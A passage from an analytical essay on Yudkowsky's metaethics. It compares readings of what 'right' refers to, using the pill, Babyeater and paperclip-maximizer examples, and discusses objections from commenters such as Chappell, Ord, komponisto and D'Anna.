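| The goods fixed by the speaker's actual idealized values | No | No, the subjects differ | Not the speaker's own | Only if their idealized values match | No |
| One fixed computation shared by humans | No | No, the subjects differ | An unusual individual's could, but not all humanity's | Yes | No |
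| A standard binding on every mind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| What Yudkowsky's words support | No, in *The Meaning of Right* | No, in a 2010 comment under *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* | Open: Bob's errors in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* all come from missing knowledge or reflection | Open: he hopes for overlap in *The Meaning of Right* | No, in *The Meaning of Right* |

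### The two readings that survive

Yudkowsky's answer about the pill rules out the readings on which "right" means whatever the speaker or the speaker's species values. His answer about the Babyeaters rules out a standard binding on every mind. The question about moving every mind rules out nothing further, because someone who believes in a universal standard can also answer no and hold that the standard applies even to minds with no intention of following it.

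That leaves Chappell's reading, on which the speaker's actual idealized values fix what "right" refers to, and the reading on which humans share one computation. Both lead to the same conclusions about the pill, the Babyeaters and the paperclip maximizer, the examples Yudkowsky relied on most, so a reader could understand all three and still not know which theory he held. The two readings differ only on the two questions he left open.

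A commenter under *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* came close to this point in 2008 by turning the pill into a definition. The commenter proposed that everyone has a program in their brain that evaluates actions, and that an evaluation is moral if it would stay the same even if the person performing the action had a different program. The commenter thought this picked out an interesting class of preferences, but saw no reason why they should vary less from person to person than any others. That is correct, because two people could have different standards that no pill would alter.

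One question is whether fully informed values can be mistaken. *The Meaning of Right* says "there's no general principle that says you're infallible", but Yudkowsky's reason is that rightness needn't match the decisions people actually make. He doesn't say that rightness could differ from what they would decide after hearing everything. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, one of Bob's possible errors is believing that God's word determines what is right. Yudkowsky expects that Bob would drop this belief, and the moral rules he based on it, if he knew the truth about the universe.

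The example of fully informed psychopaths who might refuse a cure is consistent with both surviving readings, though it may look like a case of mistaken informed values. On Chappell's reading, I can judge a psychopath's informed values by my own. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether *my* informed values could be wrong in the same way.

Yudkowsky is openly unsure whether two humans mean the same thing by "right". In *The Meaning of Right* he says that when people argue about what is right, they are comparing approximations to what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He says their conclusions might then be much closer than they are in the heat of the argument, but adds, "Or it might not."

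In *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, Yudkowsky imagines Bob and Sally arguing over which wire to cut on a bomb. They consult a standard called Enamuh, which is "humane" spelled backwards. One of them may have applied it badly or misunderstood the wiring, or they may be using one name for two standards. He says they can ignore a difference in the sixth decimal place if it doesn't change which wire to cut.

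Chappell asked in the comments what facts would show whether two people had different standards or one of them had miscalculated. Jsalvati suggested that someone who has miscalculated will get the right answer once shown the mistake. Chappell replied that there might be several ways to correct someone, each leading them to a different conclusion that they would then defend against every further argument. If so, there would be no fact about which conclusion their own standard supported. Yudkowsky's later test, whether a disagreement would survive full knowledge, has the same problem, because the answer may depend on how the person acquires the knowledge.

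Arbital settles both open questions in favor of Chappell's reading. According to the entry, "right" refers to the result of extrapolating a particular person's mind as it actually is at a particular moment. A pill can't change that result, but two people's results may differ. A person's own fully informed values can't be mistaken, because they *are* the standard. The entry even allows one person to mean different things by "right" at different ages. A woman of fifty who says she was wrong at twenty is correcting her younger self only if extrapolating her mind from either age would give much the same result.

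The entry discusses "Yudkowsky's version" of extrapolation in the third person, so it is safer to treat it as a later restatement than as evidence of what he meant in 2008.

### Toby Ord's summary: a misreading

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky rejected Toby Ord's summary of his view, that "I should X" means "I would attempt to X were I fully informed". Suppose a pill made people want to commit murder, and changed them so thoroughly that no amount of information would bring back their old values. By that definition, they should then commit murder.

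Ord had offered the summary as a question, and it was nearly right. Adding "with the values I actually have now" would have given the correct answer about the pill. Yudkowsky would still have objected that people who wonder what they should do aren't asking what they would attempt. But the five questions don't distinguish this corrected summary from Chappell's reading, because both give the same answers. The questions test which acts a reading counts as right, and two readings can agree about that while differing over what a speaker has in mind.

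Ord's later questions concern things the posts leave out, and don't rest on the same mistake. Under *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, he asked for a short statement of the theory that others could apply without knowing anything about its author. Steven answered with the account of shared moral machinery. Someone, evidently Ord, replied by asking whether one can still judge that a murderous psychopath shouldn't kill while knowing that he doesn't share that machinery. Other questions in the reply were how the standard weighs an act that gives you less fun and other people more, and whether the standard is a person's current outlook or the endpoint of their thinking.

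### Komponisto: a dispute over the label

Komponisto accepted the answers Yudkowsky had settled but still called the theory relativism. In a 2010 comment, evidently his, he even agreed that if Babyeaters looked into their own brains to decide what is right, "they'd get the wrong answer".

Komponisto and Yudkowsky were using "relativist" to refer to different columns of the table. Yudkowsky meant someone who answers yes about the pill, while komponisto meant someone who answers no to the last question. Yudkowsky answers no to both, so he is a relativist by komponisto's test but not by his own.

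Other people in the same thread had different tests. One imagined a function that takes in an agent's values and psychology and returns what that agent should do. Its output would differ for humans and Babyeaters, but this commenter didn't think it was quite relativism, because the same function would apply to everybody. Someone replied that such a function isn't objective, since it only returns ways for agents to satisfy their values. Yudkowsky would reject the function whatever it was called, because his "right" doesn't take a person as an input.

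Arbital calls the theory a form of moral realism, meaning that there is a fact of the matter about how right something is. Komponisto could accept this and still dislike the name. Choosing among these labels doesn't change any answer in the table.

### Richard Chappell: a disagreement

Chappell understood the theory's answers but thought some of them were false, because he believed that two people can disagree about abortion even if their idealized values differ.

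In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Inseparably Right*, Chappell called the existence of real moral disagreement a datum that any adequate theory has to explain. Yudkowsky agreed that moral disagreement exists, but answered in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that Chappell was entitled only to an "apparent datum". He thought nobody could be certain of such a premise before explaining exactly what it meant.

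Allan Crossman, who hadn't decided whether Yudkowsky was right, suggested that Bob and Sally might be in the same position as two children arguing about whether strawberry or chocolate ice cream is better. The children think they disagree because they falsely believe it is a deep fact about the universe that one flavor is better.

The comparison would weaken Chappell's evidence, but Yudkowsky couldn't use it freely. He promised in *The Meaning of Right* that his theory "all really does add up to moral normality", so people could keep their morals and moral arguments. If many moral arguments are like the children's, people have been making a mistake that the theory ought to correct. Yudkowsky can keep his promise only if such cases are rare among humans, which he hoped was true but hadn't shown.

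Arbital also criticizes views like Chappell's. The entry calls it "a mere word game" to insist that every reasonable mind must find paperclips pointless, when a paperclip maximizer need have no defect in its knowledge or its ability to get what it wants. It adds that insisting on this could be dangerous if it led programmers to expect that a machine with good judgment about other things would also behave well. But Chappell was relying on brute facts about what is reasonable, not on a definition. The warning gives programmers a good reason not to rely on those facts to restrain a machine, but it doesn't show that the facts don't exist. Chappell could accept that a machine might know them and ignore them.

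### Larry D'Anna: filling a gap

In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Inseparably Right*, Larry D'Anna rejected Roko's claim that there were six billion different rightnesses. D'Anna argued from the psychological unity of humankind that whatever makes us care about morality must be pretty much the same in everyone. He thought people reach different verdicts because they have considered different arguments or because they mistake local customs for morals.

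Yudkowsky gave a different answer when Roko doubted that he could produce a notion of rightness that everyone on the planet would accept. He replied that coherent extrapolated volition was meant to avoid "being a jerk", as far as possible, when building a powerful AI, not to produce such a notion. His reply gives a programmer a reason to consult everybody, but it doesn't settle whether everybody means the same thing by "right".

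D'Anna used abortion as an example. He told Chappell that people disagree about it only because some of them don't understand what souls are made of, and that the moral conclusion is obvious to anyone who knows the facts. Chappell answered that D'Anna clearly didn't know the strongest arguments against abortion. After reading one, D'Anna still thought the argument was quite wrong, but admitted that the error was "one of moral reasoning and not merely factual".

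Yudkowsky could still be right that humans share a standard, since people can reason badly from a standard they share. But he could no longer assume that knowing the facts would end the argument.

Readers could accept the rest of the theory without taking either side. George Weinberg thought everything in the post was correct, but saw no reason to believe that people's ideas of what is good would converge.
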